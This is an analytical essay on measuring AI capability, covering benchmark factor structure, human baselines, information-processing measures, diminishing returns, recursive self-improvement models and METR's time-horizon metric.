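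Researchers disagree about whether there is only one factor. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three among 29 models, which they interpret as comprehension, reasoning and the prediction of text. Zhu used a statistical rule to decide how many factors to keep, and it kept only one. But when Zhu hid a benchmark and predicted its scores from the others, three factors did slightly better than one average, explaining 81% of the variation in the economic benchmarks instead of 77%. The single average did better under another family of prediction methods, so there is some evidence for additional factors, but it is weak.

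Krakauer argues that the common factor is weakening as developers specialise. It explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the following six months, but each figure is based on only seven models. When he removes the factor, most of the remaining correlations are negative, averaging −0.24, which he interprets as hidden trade-offs between skills. However, most of this negative average follows from the arithmetic. His five benchmarks count almost equally in the factor, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The pairs that remained positively correlated, such as competition mathematics and doctoral-level science, are more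 informative.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible causes of a common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, so whatever raises that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, just as Spearman's correlations were compatible with Thomson's many small abilities.

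The essay finds one clue in its data. After the general component, the next one separates out models that are good at long computer tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, and Anthropic's Claude models cluster at that end. Since Anthropic had concentrated on coding, this looks like an ability that was developed separately, though the component is barely distinguishable from noise. In the deep world, a high index is evidence of ability even on tasks nobody has tested, whereas in the contingent world it is evidence only for the kinds of task that developers have worked on. A benchmark of something unusual that no model had trained for could help tell the two apart, but outsiders seldom know what a model has trained on.

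### From one population to another

Even a deep factor within each of two groups would not put both groups on one scale. Suppose two people and two models take a test of visual puzzles and a test of specialist science:

| | Visual puzzles | Specialist science |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 80 | 20 |
| Second person | 95 | 30 |
| First model | 20 | 70 |
| Second model | 35 | 90 |

Among the people, the one better at puzzles is also better at science, and the same is true of the models. A psychologist who studied either group alone would find a common factor. Across all four, the two best at puzzles are the two worst at science. The order within each group is clear, but whether the second person outranks the second model depends entirely on how puzzles and science are weighted. These numbers are invented, but real results show the same pattern. People without specialist training have solved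 some visual puzzles almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on certain science examinations, and many models have done the reverse.

For this reason, a human baseline on an AI index needs careful reading. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human baselines to Ho and colleagues' scale. It explains that a model at the "domain expert" level matches experts' accuracy on particular closed-ended tests. It also planned to add more axes so that the chart would not suggest that models surpass experts in every respect.

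### Whether people are general

If people are one population among many, human ability may be a poor model of generality. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way. They see people as specialists in what mattered for survival, which is why walking feels easy and chess feels hard, although chess is much easier to program. Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history. Ordinary computers can beat him, so in their view he is good only by the standards of humans, who are bad at chess.

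The example shows that the best human is far from the best possible player. But "bad at chess" also needs a reference point. The example uses the strongest programs, and Carlsen is superb compared with a player who moves at random.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They hold that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer, much as Chollet had, that real people have limited time, memory and data, and conclude that people can handle only a tiny sliver of possible problems. But there are infinitely many possible problems, so the size of the human share depends on how one weights them.

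The proposal also assumes that "general" should mean "without restriction", but few people use the word so strictly. A general store, for example, does not stock everything, but the name still distinguishes it from a shoe shop.

In place of general intelligence, Goldfeder and colleagues propose a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure it by how fast it learns. The first half of the definition requires the system to exceed people at every task, so the tasks don't need to be weighted. The second half does need weights, because people have to judge which tasks are useful, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave "utility" undefined. Measuring speed doesn't produce a single scale either, since one system may learn languages faster while another learns games faster.

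### Whether GPT-4 had already passed people

A bolder claim, made within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023, was that the model was already well past human intelligence when measured objectively, and that people missed this because they tested only what they cared about.

The argument starts from how language models learn. In the main stage of training, a model predicts each next word of a text, and every word counts equally. A person given "The parcel reached Lima, the capital of" sees a question about geography, but the model gets as much credit for predicting "capital" after "the" as for predicting "Peru". Perhaps ten words in a thousand-word article hold a fact that an examiner would ask about. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, already predicted ordinary text better than people could, except at a few carefully chosen points. GPT-4 then rivalled people at those points too, though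 its main training gave them no extra weight. The argument concludes that GPT-4's ability across all the other words must be greater still.

The argument is right that examinations test only a small part of what these models can do. Predicting text can also require real understanding, because predicting the last line of a proof may require working out the proof. But text is not a neutral domain, since people wrote it for other people, and an intelligent dolphin would predict it badly. Counting every word equally is also a choice of weights, one under which guessing a writer's habits of phrasing counts as much as knowing a fact. People never practise putting probabilities on the next word, so some of the gap between them and the models may reflect the models' training at this task. After training GPT-4 to predict text, OpenAI trained it further on what people wanted from it, which helped with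 the things people test.

One could object that a mind far beyond ours should have produced works of genius by then. Supporters could reply that people would not recognise genius in areas they neither understand nor care about. That may be true, but it makes the claim very hard to test. Another version avoids text and measures intelligence by how efficiently a system narrows down a large space of possibilities. But its supporters want to weight the possibilities, and those weights would again help determine who scores higher.

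## Information processing as a measure, and its exponential growth

Measuring how far a system narrows down possibilities is one of several proposals that replace success on tasks with something people can simply count. An information-processing measure counts computation, storage or bits of selection. It needs no examination questions, and most such counts have a true zero, which IQ lacks. These measures also support a popular argument that intelligence is growing exponentially:

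1. Intelligence is information processing.
2. People can count information processing without using humans as a reference point.
3. The counts have grown exponentially.
4. So intelligence, measured in this way, grows exponentially.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Someone who accepts only premises 2 and 3, though, can conclude only that certain counts have grown.

### What there is to count

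The main candidates differ in their units and in the decisions they leave to people:

| Measure | Unit | What it counts | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing speed | operations per second | the steps a machine can perform | what counts as a computer and as an operation |
| Storage | bits | the data a system can keep | whether copies count |
| Effective compute | operations, adjusted for better algorithms | the computation an older method would have needed for the same result | which older method, and which result |
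| External against genetic information | a ratio | what a species records outside its DNA | which records count |
| Optimisation power | bits | how rarely chance would produce an outcome this good | what the system wants, and what chance would produce |

Human purposes help decide what counts as computing, even though computing speed looks like the most neutral measure because an operation is just a simple step such as adding two numbers. To add up the world's computing power, Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity*, first had to decide what a computer is. They remark that a complete inventory would include every roulette wheel and dice cup, since each generates random numbers, though a dice cup computes something only because players read the result. They left these devices out.

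Brains are harder to include, because researchers do not agree on what counts as an operation in a brain. Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World’s Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, estimated that all general-purpose computers in 2007 could together carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second. In a passage quoted by Mother Jones (2011), they compare this with the 10^17 nerve impulses a human brain can produce each second, by which measure the computers equalled about 64 brains. Ray Kurzweil thought that copying a particular person's mind might take 10^19 calculations per second, which is more than all those computers could perform together.

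A measure of stored information depends on whether it counts copies. DNA holds 2 bits for each of about 3 billion base pairs, the letters of the genetic code, and an adult has about 60 trillion cells. That comes to 3.6 × 10^23 bits per person, about 150 times what all the world's devices held in 2007. But nearly every cell contains the same sequence, and a single copy takes up 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

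Counting operations gives a wasteful method a higher score than an efficient one, and effective compute corrects for this. Ho and colleagues report that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well, but used around a fifth of the training compute (the operations used to train a model). A raw count would score Grok 4 about five times higher. Effective compute multiplies the actual operations by how many times more efficient the method is than a reference method. If a model takes 10^25 operations to train with a method ten times as efficient as the reference, its effective compute is 10^26. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months.

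The correction depends on the reference method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. The researchers estimate a factor of about 77 at the scale of training in 2017. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the model, even if nobody improves the design. A chart of the same models could therefore show exponential progress with the LSTM as its reference and none with the transformer. The comparison also depends on human output, because it measures accuracy at predicting text that people wrote.

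*The Information of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2018), by the astrobiologist Caleb Scharf, proposes measuring a species' intelligence by comparing the information in its genes with the lasting information it produces outside them. Shakespeare's 37 plays, for example, contain 835,997 words that were not in his DNA and have survived for four centuries. Scharf estimated that people's devices produce about 2.5 × 10^18 bytes a day. At 2 bits per base pair, the genomes of 7.5 billion people contain roughly 6 × 10^18 bytes, which the devices would exceed in less than three days.

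Scharf's ratio does not refer to human abilities, but it gives Shakespeare a low score. His plays take up about 5 megabytes as plain text, while his genome took up about 800. A doorbell camera produces more than 5 megabytes within minutes. A file of random characters as long as the plays would hold more information than they do, because a computer can compress English but not random text. Recording the position of every grain in a termite mound would take far more space than *Hamlet*, so Scharf's preference for the play depends on a judgement about which details matter. He offered the ratio as a clue to intelligence and did not think it settled how to compare species.

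Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, instead counted how small a target a system hits. The calculation ranks all possible outcomes by how much the system prefers them, finds the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved, and turns that share into bits:

optimisation power = log₂(1 / share of outcomes at least as good)

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes. A system that achieves the best one scores 10 bits, because only 1 in 1,024 outcomes is that good. A system that achieves the fourth best scores 8 bits, because 4 in 1,024, or 1 in 256, are at least that good. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved.

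Yudkowsky used chance as his baseline instead of human performance because people give no credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would never find them. A program that has learned to do something obvious therefore seems to have made no progress. Counting in bits gives it credit for everything above chance.

Measuring a system's optimisation power requires someone to specify its goal. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a chance of about one in a billion, so if an observer decides afterwards that the coin's goal was the sequence it produced, the coin has 30 bits of optimisation power. Someone also has to specify what would have happened otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) describes a default distribution for this, which can represent what happens if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. A captain who brings a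 ship into port scores highly compared with a ship adrift, but hardly at all compared with one on autopilot.

The number of bits also depends on which outcomes are counted. Five books on a shelf can stand in 120 orders, so putting them in alphabetical order takes about 7 bits. If the count also includes whether each book is upside down, there are 3,840 arrangements, and arranging the shelf the same way takes about 12 bits.

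A reader objected that wealth and power also help people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization", which takes into account the resources a system uses and the variety of things it can do. This improves the definition, but someone must decide how to weigh the resources and which domains to include. Legg and Hutter faced the same choice when weighting their environments.

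Premise 2 is therefore only partly true. People can count operations or bits without comparing anything to human ability, but their choice of what to count still reflects human purposes.

### How fast the counts have grown

The evidence for premise 3 is much stronger. The first five rows below come from Hilbert and López's 2012 figures for 1986 to 2007, and the last two from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

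| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Information broadcast, mostly by television | 7% | 10 years |
| Information stored | 25% | 3.1 years |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | 2.8 years |
| General-purpose computing | 61% | 17 months |
| Computing by chips built into other devices | 86% | 13 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 150% | 9 months |
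| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 400% | 5.2 months |

All of these quantities have grown roughly exponentially, but at very different rates. Between 1986 and 2007, computing in embedded chips doubled about every 13 months, while broadcasting took a decade to double, growing about as fast as the world economy. Television carried over 90% of the information that technology transmitted. Someone who equates intelligence with information processing has to choose which of these rates to call the growth rate of intelligence.

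In a 2005 book, Kurzweil traced the longest trend, following the growth of computing power from electromechanical machines through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Each technology improved slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, and the next one took over. He argued that the combined curve was exponential or faster, and found similar curves for computer memory, DNA sequencing and internet traffic.

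Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls Kurzweil "a master of producing exponential, double exponential, and singular plots" but warns readers about data selection, a point he credits to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. If technologies are chosen because they have grown exponentially, the data will show exponential growth and leave out cases such as the cruising speed of airliners, which has barely changed since the 1960s. A curve through each era's best machines can also mislead, because whoever draws it chooses the machines. This criticism applies much less to Hilbert and López, who tried to count everything from hard disks to paper and vinyl records and reported slow growth as well as fast.

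Recent growth is also hard to dismiss as a selection effect. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2020, with fivefold as the best guess, which amounts to a total increase of about 10,000-fold. The largest training run it had identified by mid-2026, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations.

Growth at this rate cannot continue for long without a change elsewhere. About a third of the increase since 2018 has come from longer training runs, and Epoch AI expects these to reach nine months around 2027, beyond which longer runs make little economic sense. Developers could compensate by using more chips. But the computing power of new AI chips is growing only 2.5 times a year, half the rate of training compute and down from about six times in 2023. If one training run used 1% of the new chips this year, then at these rates a run would need all of them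 in less than seven years. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up chip production would require dramatic economic changes.

### Whether processing is intelligence

Premise 1 is the weakest part of the argument. A Bitcoin mining machine can compute over a hundred trillion hashes a second, and a warehouse may hold thousands of these machines. A hash is a number that a standard procedure derives from a piece of data and that changes unpredictably when the data change. Miners look for one that begins with enough zeros. Measured by operations per second, the warehouse would be among the most intelligent things on Earth, although it can only compute hashes.

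The warehouse also scores well on raw optimisation power. The chance that a hash begins with 40 binary zeros is about one in a trillion, so finding one takes 40 bits, four times as many as picking the best of 1,024 outcomes. Yudkowsky reasonably excludes the warehouse by requiring that intelligence work across domains. But his definition then depends heavily on breadth, so the number of bits is not enough to measure intelligence.

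In Hilbert and López's inventory, microcontrollers in devices such as microwave ovens and cars supplied most of the world's computing power until the mid-1990s. Graphics chips then became the main source, and by 2007 general-purpose computers supplied only 3% of the total. If information processing were intelligence, household appliances would have been a major part of the world's machine intelligence in 1990.

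Hutter asks about two agents that respond identically to every input, except that one is faster. For example, two chess programs might choose the same move in every position, one after a second and the other after ten. Universal intelligence gives them the same score. Counting operations could even favour the slower one, if it is slower because it repeats every calculation ten times on the same hardware and so performs ten times as many operations for each move. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had a similar complaint about measuring programmers' work in lines of code, which he thought people should count as "lines spent" instead of "lines produced".

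Hutter's most extreme case is a virtual world in which a computer simulates people and their surroundings, including houses, clocks and weather. If the computer is replaced with one ten times faster, the inhabitants think ten times as fast, but everything else in the simulation speeds up equally. They notice no change unless they can see the outside world, which appears to have slowed down. Total computation has increased tenfold, but nobody in the simulation has become more intelligent.

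Someone could reply that real machines do not operate in such a world. Rain, markets and opponents do not speed up when a company buys faster chips, so a faster machine gets more time to think between events. Hutter accepts that this should lead to better decisions, though he suspects there is a limit to how much thinking a fixed amount of information can support. This is a good reply, but it makes speed valuable because of what a system can do with it in a particular environment, which is a reason to measure what the system does.

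Some abilities also stop improving with speed. Noughts and crosses has a perfect strategy, and a program that has found it cannot play better on a faster computer. Programs that make poor use of their time do not improve with speed either. In a comment on MinibearRex's *SEQ RERUN: Measuring Optimization Power* (2012), a repost of Yudkowsky's essay, Richard Kennaway considered whether to measure optimisation power in bits per second. He pointed out that a desk calculator does not become intelligent if it runs a billion times faster.

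A weaker version of Premise 1, that intelligence requires information processing, is almost certainly true. But it implies only that an input to intelligence has grown exponentially. Experiments are needed to find out how much intelligence that input produces.

### Diminishing returns

The usual answer is that each increase in computing buys less than the one before. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied five fields in which computers had steadily improved:

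- In chess, ten times as much computing went with a gain of 242 Elo points, the standard rating of players' strength.
- In Go, the gain was 246 points.
- In protein folding, it was 6.7 points on a 100-point scale of how well a predicted shape matches the real molecule.
- In weather prediction, forecasts three days ahead became more accurate by a third of a degree.
- In oil exploration, the results varied by company. BP's drilling success rate rose by 43 percentage points, though wells also became harder to find each year.

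The pattern in each case is a score that rises with the logarithm of computing:

score = a + b × log₁₀(computing)

In this formula *b* is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in computing. If computing grows tenfold every five years, the score rises by *b* every five years, so exponential growth in computing produces linear growth in the score. A chess program would gain 242 points in the first five years and 242 in the next, though the second gain takes ten times as much additional computing as the first. To improve the three-day forecast by a full degree, meteorologists would need about a thousand times as much computing.

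In chess there is a simple reason for this. If each player has 10 possible moves per turn, looking four moves ahead involves 10,000 sequences, and looking six ahead involves a million. A hundredfold increase in computing therefore lets a program look only two moves further ahead. Even so, Thompson and colleagues found that computing explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement, depending on the field.

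The highest score by a language model on the Epoch Capabilities Index has also risen linearly, by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while training compute has grown fivefold each year. Models without extended reasoning had gained 6 points a year, so the faster rise came partly from a new method as well as from more compute.

Two information-processing measures can show different rates of growth for the same machine. Suppose a machine tries outcomes at random and keeps the best one. After 1,000 tries it can expect to hit roughly the best thousandth of the possibilities, which is about 10 bits of optimisation power. After 2,000 tries it can expect about 11 bits. If its speed doubles every year, its operations per second grow exponentially, but the optimisation power it achieves in a fixed running time grows by only one bit a year.

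These straight lines are partly due to the scale, since an Elo rating is a logarithm of playing strength. But this does not explain the straight line for weather forecasts, whose errors are measured in ordinary degrees.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* raises a better objection, that a small advantage in intelligence can have disproportionate effects. In chess, a player rated 242 points higher than an opponent should take about 80% of the points, and one rated 484 points higher about 94%. Similarly, a company with a hundred times its rival's computing power may be only modestly more capable and still win nearly everything. So logarithmic returns do not imply that machines will have little effect on the world. But winning 94% of the points does not make a player many times as intelligent, so the objection does not support the claim that intelligence grows exponentially.

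### Machines that speed up their own research

So far, people have set the pace at which computing grows. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, considered in 1985 what would happen if machines took over that work. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research, and that machines then become able to do it equally well. After two years, computers are twice as fast, so the machine researchers think twice as fast and achieve the next doubling in one year. The one after that takes six months:

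2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The sum never passes four, however many terms are added, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. After ten doublings the machines would be 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and the next doubling would take 17 hours. The twenty-first doubling would take about a minute.

The strongest reply to the argument from diminishing returns is that infinitely many doublings in four years would push a score up without limit, even if returns are logarithmic. Each doubling would add the same number of points, and the doublings would never run out.

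The reply assumes, however, that every doubling takes the same amount of research. In practice the easy improvements tend to come first. Machine researchers also become twice as fast with each doubling, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger:

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time each doubling takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2 years, 1 year, 6 months… | all doublings within 4 years |
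| 1.5 times as much | 2 years, 18 months, about 13 months… | all doublings within 8 years |
| Twice as much | 2 years, 2 years, 2 years… | ordinary exponential growth |
| 3 times as much | 2 years, 3 years, 4.5 years… | growth slows down |

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) examines Bostrom's model, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it, divided by the system's resistance to improvement. If a system's effort rises with its intelligence while the resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. If both rise in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear. Benthall argues that resistance will be high, because no program can be more than perfectly accurate or run faster than its hardware allows, and better data have to come from the outside world. These limits are real, but they do not show how much present systems can still improve. Machines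 can also help to design new hardware and collect data.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or training compute. In its calibration, this requires each one-unit rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper's rough estimate is about 9% per unit since the launch of coding agents, based on the gains AI engineers report from the tools. The feedback from better AI to faster AI research was therefore not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though there were signs that it was getting stronger. According to the paper, it could also weaken if any input, such as computing for experiments, runs short.

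Even with a strong enough loop, infinitely many doublings could not really fit into four years. A one-minute doubling would require engineers to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in one minute. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that infinitely many improvements fit into a finite time only if the duration of each round shrinks towards zero, which he considers highly unlikely. If no round can take less than three months, the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, and then 3 months each. Growth is then exponential again, at a factor of 16 a year. For hardware the minimum is probably longer, since a large data centre currently takes about two years to build.

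Physics also limits how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can support. Hutter thinks this would prevent a true infinity but leave enormous room for growth, because present computers are so far from the limit. The physical objections therefore rule out the infinite version of Solomonoff's argument but not a period of very rapid growth.

That growth would be in computing speed, and calling it growth in intelligence again depends on premise 1. Ord suggests that even unlimited effective compute might not produce a system that excels at everything. Much recent progress has come from training models on tasks where a program can check the answer, and it is unclear how far extra computing would help on tasks without such a check.

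## How the choice of unit makes growth look exponential or not

Two people can agree on what a measure should count and how systems rank on it, and still disagree about whether growth is exponential. If the scores only rank the systems, anyone can replace them with other numbers that keep the same order. Such a change of unit can turn a straight line into an exponential curve, or into one that reaches infinity on a particular date.

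### One machine, several curves

Suppose a chess program gains 100 Elo points a year, and compare it with a fixed opponent that was its equal at the start. A lead of *d* points corresponds to odds of

odds = 10^(d/400)

if a draw counts as half a win and half a loss. Each gain of 100 points therefore multiplies the odds by about 1.78.

| Years | Elo lead | Odds against the fixed opponent | Share of the points |
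|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.78 | 64% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.16 | 76% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 | 99% |

The Elo lead grows in a straight line, the odds double about every 14 months, and the share of points rises quickly and then levels off. A journalist could therefore describe the same games as steady progress, explosive progress or a plateau.

Elo ratings already involve a change of unit. Ord explains that they come from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a strength and sets the odds of one player beating another equal to the ratio of their strengths. A rating is the logarithm of that strength, with constants that make it resemble an older ranking system. Ratings and strengths predict the same results, so no set of games could show that either is the true scale.

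Scores with a ceiling can change shape even more. Universal intelligence has one, since no agent can score above AIXI. Let *s* be a score between 0 and 1, and say that a system improves by 0.1 a year, so that it reaches the ceiling after ten years. Now replace *s* with

u = 1 / (1 − s)

A higher *s* always gives a higher *u*, so every ranking stays the same. But *u* is 1 at the start, 2 after five years, 10 after nine years, 100 about five weeks before the end of the tenth year, and infinite at the end of it. Hutter defines a singularity as an infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time. *u* fits this definition, although *s* rose no more in the tenth year than in the first. Hutter also separates "numerical intelligence", a score such as IQ, from what people would intuitively regard as intelligence, and here it is the score that becomes infinite.

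This formula has a practical use in engineering. If a machine gets each step right with probability *s*, it takes on average 1/(1 − s) steps to make its first mistake, which is 10 steps at 90% reliability, 100 at 99% and 1,000 at 99.9%. Engineers call the equivalent in hours the mean time between failures, and it goes to infinity as reliability approaches 100%. Ord points out that reaching 100% is not paradoxical. A program that only has to tell odd numbers from even ones can be perfectly reliable, and its mean time between failures is infinite if the hardware never breaks.

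Ord borrows a distinction from physics to describe such cases. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations for a black hole contained an infinity at its edge, the event horizon, and another at its centre. Physicists took decades to establish that a better choice of coordinates removes the infinity at the edge, while no choice removes the one at the centre. An infinite mean time between failures is like the infinity at the edge, because a different choice of unit removes it.

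A bounded scale can make a large improvement look small. When a machine's reliability rises from 99% to 99.9%, its supervisor has to step in only a tenth as often. The mean time between failures rises tenfold, but the percentage rises by less than one point.

### Which claims survive

The chess example follows a general rule that takes two lines to prove. Let A be a measure of ability and write Ȧ for the rate at which it changes. Exponential growth means that the rate is proportional to the current level:

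Ȧ = kA

Now let B = log A. A logarithm changes at the rate of the original quantity divided by its level, so

Ḃ = Ȧ / A = kA / A = k

B grows by the same amount in every period, which is linear growth. Nothing about the machine has changed between the two equations.

The same step also works in reverse and can be repeated. Suppose a system scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 on some scale in four successive years. Raising 2 to the power of each score gives 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is exponential growth. Doing it again gives 2, 4, 16 and 256, which is faster than exponential, since the number doubles once in the first year, twice in the second and four times in the third. So the claim that a system's ability grows exponentially, or faster, is meaningless unless someone has justified the scale.

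Ord identifies one claim about growth that depends less on the choice of unit. Two measures are "similar" if, whenever either grows without limit, the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, so the score *u* above and log *u* both reach infinity at the end of the tenth year, though log *u* climbs far more slowly on the way. If one of two similar measures becomes infinite by a certain date, the other does as well, so researchers can look for that kind of explosion without first agreeing on a unit. The original score *s* is not similar to *u*, because it stops at 1.

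This invariance has limited practical use. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real machine to reach infinity. He also notes that the mathematical classification depends on what happens in the limit, while real growth may stop following the equations long before then. Every chart of real machines covers a finite range, over which a change of unit can straighten or bend any rising curve.

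Comparisons of durations also don't depend on the unit, provided that the durations run between the same two levels. If one company took two years to go from a model that fails a law exam to one that passes it, and a rival took one year, the rival was twice as fast whatever numbers are used to score the exam. The comparison is less secure when the two periods cover different stretches of the scale. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, made such a comparison between Anthropic's recent and earlier progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8.

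That ratio depends on the index. If an index rises by 10 points in one year and 20 in the next, progress has sped up by a factor of two. But if every 10 points stand for a doubling of ability, then ability went from 1 to 2 to 8, and the second year's gain was six times the first. A different scale could make the speed-up vanish. METR's own caveats are that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and so may overstate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

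Epoch AI also got different results from different metrics when it examined whether AI progress in general had accelerated. It found acceleration on three metrics, mostly of programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, in which models work without external tools. The fourth had only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a real acceleration.

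### Measuring machines in human minutes

The best-known exponential curve in AI since 2025 uses a familiar unit, time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. A system with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person an hour, regardless of how long the system itself takes.

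*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR estimates time horizons. METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a program to sort data into categories. METR timed engineers on each task, typically with about four attempts per task, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks, it could not get a valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. Each AI system then attempted the tasks several times without help, and a program marked each attempt as a success or failure.

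METR next fits a curve for each system. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people *t* minutes,

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here α is the system's ability, and β is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. With α = 6 and β = 1, the horizon is 64 minutes, and the system succeeds 73% of the time on 32-minute tasks and 27% on 128-minute tasks.

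The horizon is 128 minutes when α is 7 and 256 minutes when α is 8, so each added point of ability doubles it. METR's exponential curve and a straight line in α are therefore the same finding in two units, as with Ord's A and B. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on the data by estimating abilities with a more flexible method that did not assume a simple link between difficulty and time. The abilities lay almost perfectly on a straight line against the logarithm of METR's horizons. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which comes from the same family of statistical models, reports ability in points instead of converting it into minutes.

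METR argues for minutes on the grounds that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model succeeds, as its post of the same title reports. METR suggests this is because AI systems struggle more with stringing many steps together than with single steps. In 2025 METR estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Estimates that start in 2024 put the doubling time nearer four months, or eightfold growth a year.

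By the autumn of 2026 the leading systems had become too capable for the suite. Ord notes that METR did not consider its tasks long enough to estimate horizons beyond 16 hours. On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

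### Where minutes stop tracking difficulty

A doubling of the horizon means the same thing everywhere on the chart only if each doubling of human time makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with results from 26 AI systems, letting the curve that links human time to AI difficulty bend wherever the data required instead of forcing it to be straight.

The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for these systems than one that takes 3 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on the chart. Two systems with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes are almost two doublings apart, yet their chances of success differ little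 at any task length.

The evidence for this finding is decent. On all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian tried, the bent curve predicted results on tasks not used to fit it better than the straight one did. But most of the improvement came from systems of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons fall in or near the flat stretch. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest systems, so the correction changes the older part of the chart more than the recent part. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that tasks of several days or weeks may not continue the straight part of the curve.

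In other kinds of work, human time may be a poor guide to AI success from the start. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried to extend its method to understanding videos, the two were only weakly linked. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of general computer use, sorts its tasks by how long a skilled person would need. AI agents found 76% of the tasks that are hard for people hard, but also 44% of those that are easy for people. The researchers attribute this to the perception and interaction that such tasks require. A horizon in minutes would have little meaning for a system that fails at nearly half of the easy tasks for reasons unrelated to their length.

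*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates the difficulty of tasks from how AI models perform on them, then converts difficulty into human time. This would save a lot of work timing people on every new benchmark, but the conversion is only as accurate as the link between difficulty and human time, which can evidently differ between coding and using a computer.

Even where the link is strong, a horizon does not show how a system fails. Ord compares it to a mean time between failures. If so, a system with a two-hour horizon has a constant risk of failing as it works, so it would succeed on 71% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. But a system that always solves half of the two-hour tasks and never solves the other half would have the same horizon. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's public data, argues that the horizon curve alone cannot show how the risk of failure builds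 up during a task, but that repeated runs can.

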